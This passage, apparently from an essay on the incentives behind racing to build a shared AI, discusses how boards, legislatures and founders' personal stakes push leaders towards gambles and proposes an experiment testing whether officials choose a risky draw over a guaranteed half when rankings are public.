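Organisations can make their leaders more or less competitive. A president needs money from a legislature and a chief executive needs the support of a board, and some of those people will prefer a safe share of the gains. They can also push a cautious leader towards rivalry, as Congress did when it resisted sharing the Moon landing. Leaders also don't bear all the risks they take. A founder whose company loses the race will usually stay rich, but would get much of the fame if it won, so the founder can benefit from taking a gamble that is bad for the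 company.

None of the experiments described here offers the choice that matters most for a shared AI, between a guaranteed half and a fair draw for the whole, with no further rounds. McBride and Skaperdas came closest, but the prospect of future income gave their players a reason to gamble unrelated to rank. A better test would offer pairs of officials or executives this choice over a sum of money, publishing a ranking of the results for some pairs and keeping the results private for others. If many more people chose the draw when the ranking was public, they would be gambling for position. Adding a third option, to split the money equally and draw only for first place in the ranking, would show whether they wanted all the money as well or only first place.
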